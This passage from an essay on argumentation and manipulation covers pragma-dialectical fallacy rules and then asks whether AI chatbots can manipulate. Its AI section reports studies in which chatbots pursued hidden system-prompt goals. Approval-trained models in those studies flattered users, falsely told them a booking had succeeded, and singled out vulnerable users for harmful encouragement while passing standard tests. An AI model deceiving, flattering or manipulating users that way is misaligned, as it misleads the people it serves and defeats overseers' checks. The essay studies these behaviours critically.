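The contrast is harder to apply to people who want both agreement and a result, as most persuaders do. A shopkeeper who truthfully tells a customer that a coat suits her hopes for a sale, but he will also answer her questions about the lining. Habermas allows people to pursue their own goals in communicative action, provided they do so through claims that the other person is free to reject. This condition does not settle how hard the shopkeeper may press his case, or what he may emphasise, while still arguing fairly.

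### The critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a more detailed standard in the 1980s, which they called *pragma-dialectics*. They treat an argument as an exchange between someone who defends a view and someone who doubts it. Their central idea is the *critical discussion*, an ideal exchange in which people resolve a difference of opinion on the merits of the arguments. Real quarrels rarely go like this, but analysts can compare them with the ideal. The theory has since changed in some respects, and *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) describes its current form.

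Suppose that two sisters, Nora and Beth, have inherited their father's house. In a critical discussion they would go through four stages:

1. In the *confrontation stage*, they find out that Nora wants to sell the house and that Beth is against it.
2. In the *opening stage*, they establish what they both accept, such as a surveyor's estimate for the roof.
3. In the *argumentation stage*, Nora defends her view against Beth's doubts.
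4. In the *concluding stage*, they decide whether she has succeeded. Either Nora gives up her view or Beth gives up her doubts.

The theory has ten rules for these stages. The table puts them in plain words and adds an invented breach of each.

| Rule | What it requires | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Let other people put forward views and doubts. | Nora says that Beth hardly visited their father, so she has no right to an opinion. |
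| 2. Obligation to Defend | Defend your view if somebody asks you to. | "Take it from me, we have to sell." |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only views that the other person has put forward. | Beth wants to let the house, but Nora attacks the idea of leaving it empty. |
| 4. Relevance | Give arguments, and make sure they bear on your view. | "After all I did for Dad, you owe me this." |
| 5. Unexpressed Premise | Take responsibility for what you leave unsaid, and do not invent what others left unsaid. | "So you think money doesn't matter." |
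| 6. Starting Point | Do not pretend that something is agreed, or deny that it is. | Beth accepted the surveyor's estimate last week and now denies it. |
| 7. Validity | If you spell out your reasoning in full, make it logically valid. | "If we can't afford the roof, we must sell. We can afford it, so we needn't sell." |
| 8. Argument Scheme | Use a suitable kind of argument, and use it correctly. | Nora relies on a neighbour's son, who knows nothing about property, for a forecast of house prices. |
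| 9. Concluding | Give up a view you have failed to defend, or a doubt that somebody has answered. | Beth shows that they can pay for the roof, and Nora insists on selling without giving another reason. |
| 10. Language Use | Speak clearly, and do not twist other people's words. | Nora says she wants to "sort the house out", knowing that Beth will think she means repairs. |

Van Eemeren and Garssen call every breach of the rules a *fallacy*, so the word covers much more than bad logic. They also split up some traditional fallacies. Appeals to authority, for example, can obstruct a discussion in different ways and so break different rules. A speaker who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" breaks the second rule by refusing to defend his view. If he merely parades his own good qualities, he breaks the fourth, and if he cites someone who is not an expert in the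 field, he breaks the eighth.

### Strategic manoeuvring

People who argue usually want both to win and to be reasonable. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006) call the effort to do both at once "strategic maneuvering". A speaker can do this by choosing which of the available points to make, adapting them to the audience, and wording them effectively. These choices are legitimate, but her manoeuvring *derails* when she puts winning ahead of being reasonable and breaks one of the rules.

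Nora could argue for the sale in three ways. In each case the roof will cost £40,000 within two years, the sisters do not have the money, and they could earn £18,000 in that time by letting the house.

- *A sound argument.* "I think we should sell. The roof will cost £40,000 and we haven't got it. We could let the house, but that would only bring in £18,000 before the work has to start. Can you see another way to pay for it?"
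- *An acceptable manoeuvre.* "You always say that a house needs a family in it. The roof will cost £40,000 and we haven't got it. I can't bear to think of the place standing empty with buckets on the landing. Let's sell it to people who can look after it."
- *A derailment.* "When Dad died, we agreed to sell if the repairs got too expensive. The roof will cost £40,000 and we haven't got it, so now we only have to choose an estate agent."

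Nora's sound argument satisfies the Argument Scheme Rule. She argues from consequences, which is proper only if keeping the house would leave them with a bill they cannot pay. She has checked the most obvious way of paying it, and she asks Beth whether there are others.

When Nora talks about families and buckets, she picks the points that suit her and leaves out the rent. But Beth does say that houses need families, so Nora keeps to the Starting Point Rule. She also keeps to the Relevance Rule, because she gives a reason along with the buckets. If Beth asks about letting the house, Nora will have to answer.

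The version about the agreement breaks the Starting Point Rule. After the funeral, the sisters had agreed only to get a survey and talk again. Beth remembers little of that week and assumes Nora must be right. She now thinks they are discussing how to carry out a decision that they have not actually made.

Beth may well miss the trick, because reminding people of what they have agreed to is fair. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser point out that fallacies have sound counterparts like this one, and that people normally presume others are being reasonable. A speaker who wants to keep seeming reasonable will tend to stretch an accepted kind of argument rather than abandon argument.

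Threats can look like fair arguments too. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2015) gives the example of Sally, who is tired of hearing John's dog bark at night. She could say outright that she will harm the dog, or she could "strongly advise" John to stop the barking and add that he would not like it if somebody harmed his beloved dog. The second version resembles ordinary advice about bad consequences, such as a doctor telling a patient to drink less to avoid liver disease. But the doctor would not cause the disease, while Sally is threatening to harm the dog herself and says "somebody" to make the danger seem to come from someone else.

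Personal attacks are harder to judge because they are sometimes relevant. In *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, Garssen (2008) judges an attack by what it responds to. If a man supports his opinion of a bridge by saying he is an engineer, his opponent may ask whether he is one. If he has made no such claim, telling him he knows nothing about bridges is an attempt to shut him out of the discussion, which breaks the Freedom Rule.

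Garssen discusses an example from Dutch television in January 2007. The journalist Jort Kelder said that the lawyer Bram Moszkowicz was morally wrong to have defended a businessman and later that businessman's enemy. He also called Moszkowicz a "Mafia pal". On another programme that night, Moszkowicz described Kelder as a quizmaster and pseudo-journalist who knew nothing about such matters. Garssen thinks that only Moszkowicz broke the Freedom Rule, because Kelder was criticising the lawyer's conduct, whereas Moszkowicz attacked Kelder for lacking legal expertise he had never claimed. This analysis favours the person who attacks first. Calling Moszkowicz a "Mafia pal" may not break the Freedom Rule, but Kelder still owed his audience an argument for the label.

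Whether an argument is legitimate also depends on the setting. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser note that a lawyer can properly settle a point in court by citing a statute, but a speaker in a public debate may not be able to, since people may be debating whether the law is any good. Van Eemeren and colleagues even accept some threats as legitimate, such as parents at the breakfast table telling a disobedient child what will happen if she keeps refusing.

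### Fallacies without manipulation

Nora may honestly believe that she and Beth agreed to sell. She would still be breaking the Starting Point Rule, since there was no such agreement, but it would be harsh to call her a manipulator. Emediato (2023), in *Manipulação e argumentação*, uses the traditional word *paralogism* for an honest mistake in reasoning and contrasts it with an intentional fallacy. He notes that both can have the same effect on the hearer, just as Beth would lose the house whether or not Nora was sincere.

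Árvay (2007), in *The Analysis of Manipulation in Hungarian and American Written Advertising Discourse*, also separates fallacy from manipulation. She examined sixty advertisements from each country and found that the most common manipulative strategies in both sets were appeals to sentiment, false claims about causes, and false or misrepresented facts. But she classed some fallacious arguments as non-manipulative, so by her standard, counting every fallacy as manipulation would overstate how manipulative the advertisements were.

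Ana Laura Nettel and Georges Roque try to identify what must be added to persuasion to make it manipulation. They see argument and persuasion as separate fields that partly overlap. A mathematician can prove a theorem to people who already believe it, and a tune can sell soap without any argument. Nettel and Roque call the overlap *persuasive argumentation*, which includes some stories and pictures as well as *enthymemes*, arguments that leave something unsaid. When Nora says they cannot pay for the roof, she leaves Beth to supply the premise that people should not keep a house they cannot repair. In *The Enthymeme Between Persuasion And Argumentation* (2010), Nettel opposes the idea that persuasion is roughly the same as manipulation.

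Nettel and Roque describe manipulation as a deliberate strategy that combines dissimulation and constraint. Manipulators hide their real aims or methods, and they restrict the other person's choice, for instance by leaving out relevant reasons or alternatives. If Nora invents the agreement, she does both, because she conceals what she is doing and makes Beth think the choice has already been made. If she misremembers it, she restricts Beth's choice just as much, but she isn't hiding anything.

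The speech about the buckets is harder to judge. Nora is open about wanting to sell, but she does not mention the rent. If she thought the rent was too small to matter, the speech is persuasive argumentation. If she brought up the buckets to keep Beth from thinking about tenants, she comes much closer to manipulating Beth, even though her words are the same and she has not broken any of the ten rules. The rules therefore cannot fully replace asking what the speaker was trying to do.

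### Emotion, advocacy and omission

Under the Relevance Rule, people may not defend a view merely by appealing to feelings, but an emotional appeal that also gives a reason can be acceptable. In the daughter's letter to her elderly father about his driving, the picture of the children in his car vividly reminds him of a real danger. Her sleepless night is a reason for him to feel sorry for her, but not evidence of how well he sees. Her remark that everyone in the family agrees is also weak support, unless some of them have ridden with him recently.

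So an analyst can accept one part of the letter and reject another. This is more informative than a single verdict on the whole, but it may miss what troubles most readers. It is harder for the father to dispute his daughter's distress than a claim about his eyesight, because he would seem heartless. Pragma-dialecticians treat some appeals to pity as breaches of the Freedom Rule because they pressure the other person to drop his objections.

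The rules can also explain nagging, which was a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager may give her parents arguments for a new phone. If they answer all of them and she keeps demanding the phone for a month, she is openly breaking the Concluding Rule.

None of the ten rules requires speakers to volunteer the case against their own view, so one-sided advocacy can comply with all of them. Speakers must answer objections, but only once somebody raises them. This usually works well in court, where a barrister can leave out whatever hurts her client because another barrister will bring it up and the judge hears both. The nurse who did not know to ask her financial adviser about charges had nobody to raise the question for her, so he could follow the rules without ever mentioning the charges. An AI system that gives one person dozens of true facts in favour of one side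 raises the same problem.

An analyst could try to handle omissions with the Argument Scheme Rule. An argument from good consequences is sound only if bad ones do not outweigh them, so an adviser who recommends a fund for its growth and ignores its charges has not used the argument correctly. The analyst can raise the objection that the nurse did not raise. By this test, the campaigner against the bypass also argued badly when she left out the accidents.

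ICAR observes that speakers always arrange what they say to present a particular view of reality, and that calling all speech manipulative for that reason would be an exaggeration. Omissions are also hard to detect, as Árvay reports from a pilot study of advertising. Withholding information was not among the three most common strategies in the advertisements she studied, but that may partly be because an analyst cannot see what an advertiser chose to leave out.

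### Criticising political texts

Martin Reisigl and Ruth Wodak apply the rules to politics as part of their *discourse-historical approach*, a branch of critical discourse studies that combines close study of texts with research into the history behind them. Their 2001 book *Discourse and Discrimination* is about racist, antisemitic and nationalist language, much of it from Austria.

Reisigl and Wodak look for *topoi*, which are standard, often unstated steps from an argument to a conclusion. In the *topos of burden*, the step is that a country burdened by a problem should act to reduce that burden. This can be reasonable, as when a health official shows that a town has too few doctors for its population and argues for hiring more. Reisigl and Wodak therefore use the pragma-dialectical rules to distinguish fair uses of a topos from fallacious ones.

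Imagine a leaflet that reads, "Four hundred refugees have come to our town since spring. You can't get a doctor's appointment. The boat is full. People who disagree have never had to wait for a doctor." An analyst could make several criticisms:

- The leaflet suggests that refugees caused the shortage of appointments. If appointments were equally scarce before they came, it breaks the Argument Scheme Rule.
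- A boat that takes on too many people sinks, but a town can hire doctors. The comparison is a false analogy, which also breaks the Argument Scheme Rule.
- The last sentence dismisses opponents because of who they are and does not answer them. It breaks the Freedom Rule.

Someone who opposes the town accepting more refugees could agree with all of these criticisms and use them to write a better leaflet. This makes the criticisms useful evidence against the worry that critical analysts find manipulation only in speeches by politicians they dislike.

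Reisigl and Wodak also use knowledge from outside the text. An analyst who knows that Swiss politicians used the image of a full boat during the Second World War to defend turning refugees away will find the image more sinister in the leaflet. None of the ten rules covers this kind of knowledge. Reisigl and Wodak call the search for contradictions and fallacies in the text itself *immanent critique*. In *socio-diagnostic critique*, they use their knowledge of society and history to expose a text's manipulative purposes, and in *prospective critique* they suggest how people could communicate better. Analysts can learn more about the leaflet from socio-diagnostic critique than from immanent critique, but their conclusions depend more on their own political views, and the leaflet's author may never have heard of the Swiss debate.

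Even immanent critique involves some interpretation, because political texts rarely set out complete arguments. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that when the evidence doesn't settle what a text means, pragma-dialecticians charitably choose the reading that best serves a critical discussion, though they admit that such choices remain arbitrary. A charitable reader might take "You can't get a doctor's appointment" as a separate complaint about the health service. Someone who already distrusts the party will read it as blaming refugees, and may well be right.

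### What people find unreasonable

The ten rules would be of little practical use if only theorists accepted them. *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2011) summarises a long project that tested whether ordinary people accept them too. The researchers ran about fifty experiments on 24 types of fallacy. Participants read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the last contribution was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral. The researchers avoided controversial topics and never asked participants about the rules directly.

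In one dialogue, someone says that a Ford simply drives better, and the other person replies, "How would you know? You don't know the first thing about cars." Participants also rated fair contributions that looked similar. In one, a scientist boasts of his integrity, and his opponent points out that the scientist has twice been caught tampering with his results. The table gives some of the average ratings.

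| What the last speaker does | Fallacy | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Makes an indirect threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Attacks the other person's knowledge or character | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Accuses the other person of having a personal interest | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Accuses the other person of the same fault | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Appeals to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Appeals to what most people think | 2.77 | 5.88 |
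| Treats a claim as proved because nobody has disproved it | 2.56 | 5.56 |

People clearly objected to most of the fallacies, and nearly all the differences between fallacies and fair contributions were statistically significant. The main exception was a fallacy in which someone rejects a claim because its consequences would be unwelcome. It scored 3.92, against 4.39 for a sound argument with a similar form. Garssen reports that he and his colleagues ran further tests, which ruled out bad manners as the explanation for the low rating of personal attacks.

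When the researchers repeated the experiment in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, participants ranked the three kinds of personal attack in the same order. They always rated attacks on a person's knowledge or character as the least reasonable and "you do it too" as the most reasonable. But they consistently found "you do it too" unreasonable in scientific discussions, so the researchers do not conclude that it is acceptable. In everyday life, people may think it fair to expect others to practise what they preach.

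In another experiment, 56 secondary-school pupils rated personal attacks and estimated how their friends or relatives would rate them. The two sets of ratings did not differ significantly, and van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that people expect others to share their standards. Another 59 pupils rated how far the same kinds of attack violated a norm. Attacks on knowledge or character averaged 2.97, where 1 meant an absolute violation, and fair contributions averaged 4.76. So people seem to think they can reproach someone for arguing unreasonably.

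These results support the theory but cover only part of it. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, the experiments tested breaches of the Freedom, Obligation to Defend, Argument Scheme and Concluding Rules, but not of the Starting Point Rule, which Nora broke when she invented the agreement. Participants may also have disliked a fallacy for some reason other than the rule the researchers had in mind.

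Condemning a fallacy is also much easier than noticing one. The researchers deliberately used clear cases and asked participants to judge them from outside, whereas Beth is grieving and has no reason to think that her sister is tricking her. Disguising a fallacy seems to help, since participants found indirect threats far less objectionable than direct ones. Van Eemeren and colleagues later designed dialogues in which speakers present threats as friendly advice, because they expected people to judge these less harshly than undisguised threats. If people usually recognised fallacies as easily in real life as in the experiments, speakers who wanted to win would have little reason to use them.

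### Who takes part

The main objection to all these rules is that people can obey every one of them in a discussion that is unfair from the start. Suppose a television channel invites a minister and an opposition politician, but no asylum seekers, to debate housing for asylum seekers. The politicians let each other speak, defend their views, use accurate figures and concede points they have lost. Neither has broken the Freedom Rule, because neither has stopped the other from speaking. But before the confrontation stage began, somebody at the channel decided whose doubts the audience would hear, and so gave the politicians what van Dijk calls privileged access to public discourse.

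Pragma-dialecticians reply that the rules were never meant to be enough. They distinguish the rules from *higher-order conditions*, which concern the people who argue and the society they live in. Participants must be willing and able to discuss things reasonably, and free to speak without fear of more powerful people. Where these conditions do not hold, following the rules does not guarantee a reasonable outcome. Habermas goes further and makes access part of the standard for fair argument. He holds that everyone capable of speaking may take part, question any claim and introduce new ones, and that nobody may use force to prevent this.

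This reply concedes that an analyst who finds no fallacies in the television debate can say that the politicians argued well, but not that their conclusion has survived the objections it should have faced. Still, it helps to criticise the arguments separately from the choice of guests. The minister's argument may be sound even though the channel chose its guests badly, and a false statistic would still be false if the channel had invited an asylum seeker.

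Unequal skill at arguing is another difficulty. According to Emediato, Robert-Vincent Joule and Jean-Léon Beauvois consider argument a difficult, elitist art. They believe power and manipulation are the only effective ways to get people to do what one wants, so people without power are left with manipulation. Van Dijk, by contrast, looks for manipulation mainly among the powerful.

Joule and Beauvois overstate the difficulty of arguing, since small children can give reasons for wanting to stay up late. But a strict judge of fallacies could easily favour people with practice in arguing. If a tenant bursts into tears at the council office and says she can't go on like this, she seems to be appealing to pity. The council's lawyer can refuse her a new flat in a letter that contains no fallacies. The charitable reading that pragma-dialecticians recommend would help the tenant. Her children sleep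 in a room with mould on the walls, which is a good reason to move them, and an official who asked her a question or two would find that out.

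## Can an AI system manipulate without intentions or social rank?

People who take advice from a chatbot often cannot tell whose advice it is, whereas Beth knew that her sister Nora was the one telling her they had already agreed to sell the house. Suppose the nurse with the pension asks the chatbot on a pension company's website, instead of the financial adviser, whether to move her savings into the company's fund. The chatbot replies that the fund has grown faster than her present scheme and offers to start the transfer. It does not mention the charges or the guaranteed income she would give up.

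At least four parties could count as the speaker here: the language model that produced the words, the developer that trained the model, the pension company that put it on its website, and the company employee who wrote the *system prompt*. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation and that users do not normally see.

### Whose reply is it?

If the employee wrote "Recommend the Growth Fund, and mention charges only if the customer asks", he used a chatbot to do what the adviser did in person. Under most accounts of manipulation, he would be to blame, along with any manager who told him to write it.

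But perhaps the prompt only asked the chatbot to help customers with their pensions, and it left out the charges because the developer had trained the model on users' ratings, which favoured cheerful replies. Then nobody at either company wanted the nurse to overlook the charges, and it is hard to name a person who manipulated her. Or perhaps the chatbot nearly always mentions the charges and made a chance mistake by leaving them out this time. The nurse reads the same sentences in each case, so she cannot tell which happened.

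In his 2025 chapter, Klenk argues that generative AI encourages people to experience its output as if an agent had produced it, even when they know that none did. To the nurse, it seems that a single, patient assistant is talking, so she may not even think about the companies behind it. Klenk adds that relying on such systems can make it unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy the systems and users.

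The Cardiff University blog post *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* distinguishes AI that passes on influence created by people from AI that generates the influence itself. In the second case, a business with no bad intentions may manipulate its customers unwittingly. The chatbot is then a little like the disciple who repeats a false creed, although unlike the disciple, it doesn't believe what it says.

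### A goal in the prompt

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, made an early attempt to describe manipulation by AI that no designer intended. They did not settle on a definition, but proposed four features to look for: the system's incentives, its intent, the covertness of its influence and the harm it does. Later researchers have often used a simpler criterion than human intention, which is whether the influence serves a goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experts often describe manipulation as influencing people in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

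In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give chatbots hidden goals. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some chatbots had no hidden goal, some had a harmful one that served the system's owner, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot, and some had a "prosocial" one that served the user's wellbeing. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which builds on this study, cites it as evidence that chatbots with hidden goals can measurably change people's beliefs in the short term.

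The prompts with hidden goals also told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a goal by itself. However, Shen and colleagues report that a hidden goal alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies in a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues. A business may therefore only need to give a chatbot a goal, without telling it which tactics to use.

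A goal in the prompt is good evidence, because anyone with access to the prompt can read it. But it is hardly a substitute for human intention, since a person normally wrote it. A hidden goal may also be good for the user. A chatbot secretly instructed to get lonely users to phone a friend would fit the 2026 definition just as well as one that tries to keep them online. Shen and colleagues therefore ask separately whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong. They judge whether it is wrong by whom the influence benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the resulting decision, and how unequal the parties are in power.

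### Training on approval

A chatbot can also acquire something like a goal that nobody wrote down. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains language models on people's judgments of their replies. Replies that people approve of receive a reward, and training makes similar replies more likely. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward in training. When the reward is approval, a chatbot therefore has an incentive to do whatever wins approval, including using a confident tone that hides a wrong answer.

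Suppose 100 people show a chatbot their plans for opening a café. An accurate reply explaining that the café will probably lose money gets 60 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. A flattering reply calling the plan inspired gets 75 up and 25 down. If each thumb up counts as 1 and each thumb down as −1, the accurate reply averages 0.2 and the flattering one averages 0.5.

Suppose the model starts by flattering people one time in ten. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. In a simple form of this training, replies that score above the average become more common and those below it become rarer. Flattery is 0.27 above the average and accuracy is 0.03 below, so the model flatters more people in the next round. As long as people keep rating the replies the same way, this continues until the model flatters nearly everyone. Nobody asked for this, and a quarter of the users disliked it. If people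 rated the replies a year later, after the cafés had failed, accuracy might well score higher.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

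In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful things they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2 per cent of the users respond well to encouragement, and gave these users descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else sensible advice. If 98 users in 100 prefer honesty, a model that treats everyone alike can please at most 98 of them, by being honest, while a model that can recognise the other two can please all 100.

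Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

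The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, but these are also small and old by current standards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said it believed that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and down, had together weakened the part of its training that limited flattery. This explanation fits the experiment well, though a company's account of its own product is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

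### From incentives to intent

An incentive to manipulate does not prove that a system manipulates. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never discover the behaviour that would earn it more reward, and that a system may also mislead somebody by chance. To separate systematic patterns from accidents, they add *intent* as a criterion. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this does not attribute a mind to the system, and they concede that there is no agreed way to measure such intent.

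Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a more exact test, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts. A system causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose one way of behaving over another. The test is whether the system would still prefer what it did if the outcome were certain anyway. For example, if the user were going to believe in the flight booking whatever the chatbot said, and the chatbot would then do just as well by telling the truth, it lied in order to produce that belief. Klenk's question about whether the meditation app's designers would have sent the same reminders without a good reason works in much the same way.

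Researchers can run a rough version of this test without looking inside a model. Williams and colleagues presented the same user to the trained therapist chatbot twice, once as gullible and once as independent, and the replies changed accordingly. Such a change is much better evidence of a systematic pattern than a single bad reply.

They also let the model write its reasoning on a scratchpad that users could not see. Its notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A person who sincerely believed such notes would probably not be a manipulator by Noggle's 1996 definition, since she would be trying to move the other person towards what she thought best. But Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply, so we cannot use the notes to establish whether the model was manipulating users.

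Researchers still disagree about whether the definition of manipulation should require intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, includes the word "deliberately" in its definition. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. He judges a statement by whether it leads people away from what they would believe or choose under better conditions, roughly with the relevant information and time to think. By that standard, the chatbot that left out the charges manipulated the nurse if she would have kept her old pension after reading about them, whatever caused the omission.

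A definition of manipulation that drops intention altogether covers too many cases. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post by philosophers who favour an intention-free account, describes a man called Daniel. Another person's influence suddenly fills him with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. That influence bypasses his reasoning, but the philosophers do not think the other person has manipulated him. They hope to revise their account to exclude such cases, and admit that otherwise people may not really know what they mean when they say machines manipulate them. Requiring a systematic pattern would probably exclude Daniel's case, because the influence on him was a coincidence, but not the case of the chatbot therapist, which reliably picked out the users it could encourage.

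### Flattery that nobody planned

The café owners are a harder case than the therapist's patients. A chatbot that calls a bad business idea inspired may not be planning anything, even in Carroll and colleagues' loose sense. People also often flatter one another without anybody calling it manipulation, as when an aunt praises her nephew's café because she is fond of him.

The account by Susser and colleagues is hard to apply because it requires the manipulator to act on purpose. Klenk's account, which is based on indifference to reasons, fits better. Training selected the flattering reply because people liked it, and they would have liked it whether or not the plan was good. If the chatbot praises sound and hopeless plans alike, the café owner can learn nothing about his own plan from its praise. He probably won't know this, and may borrow £30,000 because of the praise.

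This is a good reason to call approval-trained flattery manipulative when it affects a decision that matters to the user, even though no one planned it. It doesn't justify calling every compliment from a chatbot manipulative. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of polite exaggeration, so an isolated "great question" may just be imitation. An investigator would want to check whether the chatbot keeps praising the plan as the plan gets worse, and whether it will describe the plan's faults when asked. A chatbot that frankly lists them on request leaves the user much freer to judge for himself than one that keeps reassuring him.

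### Are people the only manipulators?

A sceptic can accept all the experimental results and still deny that any machine has manipulated anyone, because in the sceptic's view only people manipulate and AI is their instrument. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) similarly defines manipulation by AI as influence that somebody intentionally designed to bypass a person's reasoning, for the benefit of whoever is using the AI.

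Habermas's theory of communicative action gives some support to the sceptic who doubts that AI systems can manipulate. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in his sense, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on the norms that guide them. If a chatbot cannot sincerely seek agreement, it is doubtful that a chatbot can pretend to. However, the article accepts that chatbots affect how their users communicate.

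The sceptical view also keeps the blame on people who can answer for what happened. A pension company should not be able to excuse itself by saying that its software did the manipulating. People who reject the sceptical view can insist on this too. Carroll and colleagues attribute a kind of intent to AI systems but stress that designers remain responsible for making them safe.

The sceptic has more trouble with the 2 per cent of users whom the therapist chatbot learned to encourage. If a developer trained a product this way without knowing the risk, nobody would have intended to influence those users badly, or even known who they were. The sceptic has to say either that the developer manipulated them or that nobody did. Baron's idea that a manipulator may be merely reckless makes the first answer plausible if the developer has read the research and still trains on approval without checking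 the results. If the developer could not have known the risk, the sceptic can coherently call the problem something more like a dangerous product defect. But a warning about that defect would have to describe what other people call manipulation, such as finding vulnerable users and telling them what they want to hear.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, wants researchers to decide what they mean by manipulation and then work out what designing a non-manipulative system would require, since the requirements depend on the definition. If manipulation is hidden influence, for example, the pension company might satisfy the requirement with a notice that its chatbot recommends the company's own fund. If it is indifference to reasons, a notice would not be enough, and the company would have to check whether the replies tell customers what they need to know. A designer can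 meet either requirement without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions.

### The developer's rank

A language model belongs to no dominant group, but the company that developed it may, and so may meet van Dijk's criterion of power. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, a larger audience than any newspaper has. Developers also influence what a model says when users do not specify what they want. Gillings, Kohn and Mautner (2024) explain in *The rise of large language models* that developers train a model on huge quantities of text, then strengthen the patterns they consider desirable and weaken the others. Only the largest technology companies can readily afford the computing equipment this training requires.

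In an article for critical discourse analysts, Gillings and colleagues argue that language models favour the views of people who already publish the most. Around 93 per cent of the words in an early training set for ChatGPT were English, and when researchers had ChatGPT complete the World Values Survey, its answers most resembled those of Americans. Gillings and colleagues also cite evidence that people who accept a model's writing suggestions can come to share the opinions in them.

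Their article is mainly theoretical, but other discourse analysts have begun to study actual conversations. *Why do I flake at the last minute?* (2025) examines chatbot conversations in which people ask about themselves, drawn from two large collections. It concludes that these exchanges reproduce neoliberal ideas about managing one's emotions and taking personal responsibility. For instance, a chatbot might give a woman who keeps cancelling on her friends plenty of advice about her habits without asking about her night shifts. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) proposes that regulators ask whose positions models reproduce and whose they suppress. This research is still scarce, and IPSA's *Discourse and Society*, a call for papers from the International Political Science Association, mentions only a few studies.

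A bias in a model's default answers is closer to Fairclough's power behind discourse, like the reporters' habit of telephoning ministers, and is not by itself manipulation. Van Dijk's definition of manipulation would fit much better if a developer trained its model to play down evidence against the company's products.

The definition also gives odd results when the developer and the deployer are different. Suppose a man working alone uses a famous model to sell worthless vitamins. He intends to mislead his customers but has no social rank, while the developer has rank but no intention to mislead. An analyst who requires both in the same speaker will find no manipulator, even though the customers were misled into buying the vitamins.

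Chatbots may also have more information about their users than newspapers or politicians have about their audiences. The nurse's financial adviser knew only what was on her application form. Somebody who talks to a chatbot every evening may tell it about her debts, her marriage and her health. Klenk suggests that people disclose more to a system that seems patient and nonjudgmental. A newspaper editor can guess that many readers worry about money, but he cannot write a different front page for each of them.

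The comparison with newspapers holds because a few organisations strongly influence what many people read, and readers cannot easily notice what they leave out. It fails on authorship. Gillings and colleagues note that an analyst can usually find out who wrote a newspaper article, or at least the paper's politics and owner. They compare a traditional collection of texts to labelled items in a cupboard, and a language model's output to what comes out of a food blender. They conclude that analysts cannot tell whose voice they are hearing, so power relations remain obscured. That is true of the millions of people whose writing went into the model, but less true of the companies, which are easy to name and could disclose their prompts and training methods.

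Critics can also check a newspaper more easily than a chatbot. When the paper in the election campaign failed to report the candidate's acquittal, her supporters could point to the omission in the April editions. Only the nurse sees what the chatbot told her, and another customer may get a different reply to the same question. An editor approved the newspaper's front page, whereas nobody at the pension company read the chatbot's reply before it was sent. Politicians are even easier to challenge, because opponents can interrupt them, as MPs did with Blair.

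But the nurse has one advantage over the newspaper's readers, who could not learn from the April editions what the editor had left out. She can ask the chatbot what the fund charges, and it may well tell her.

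## Is an AI that persuades with facts arguing fairly?

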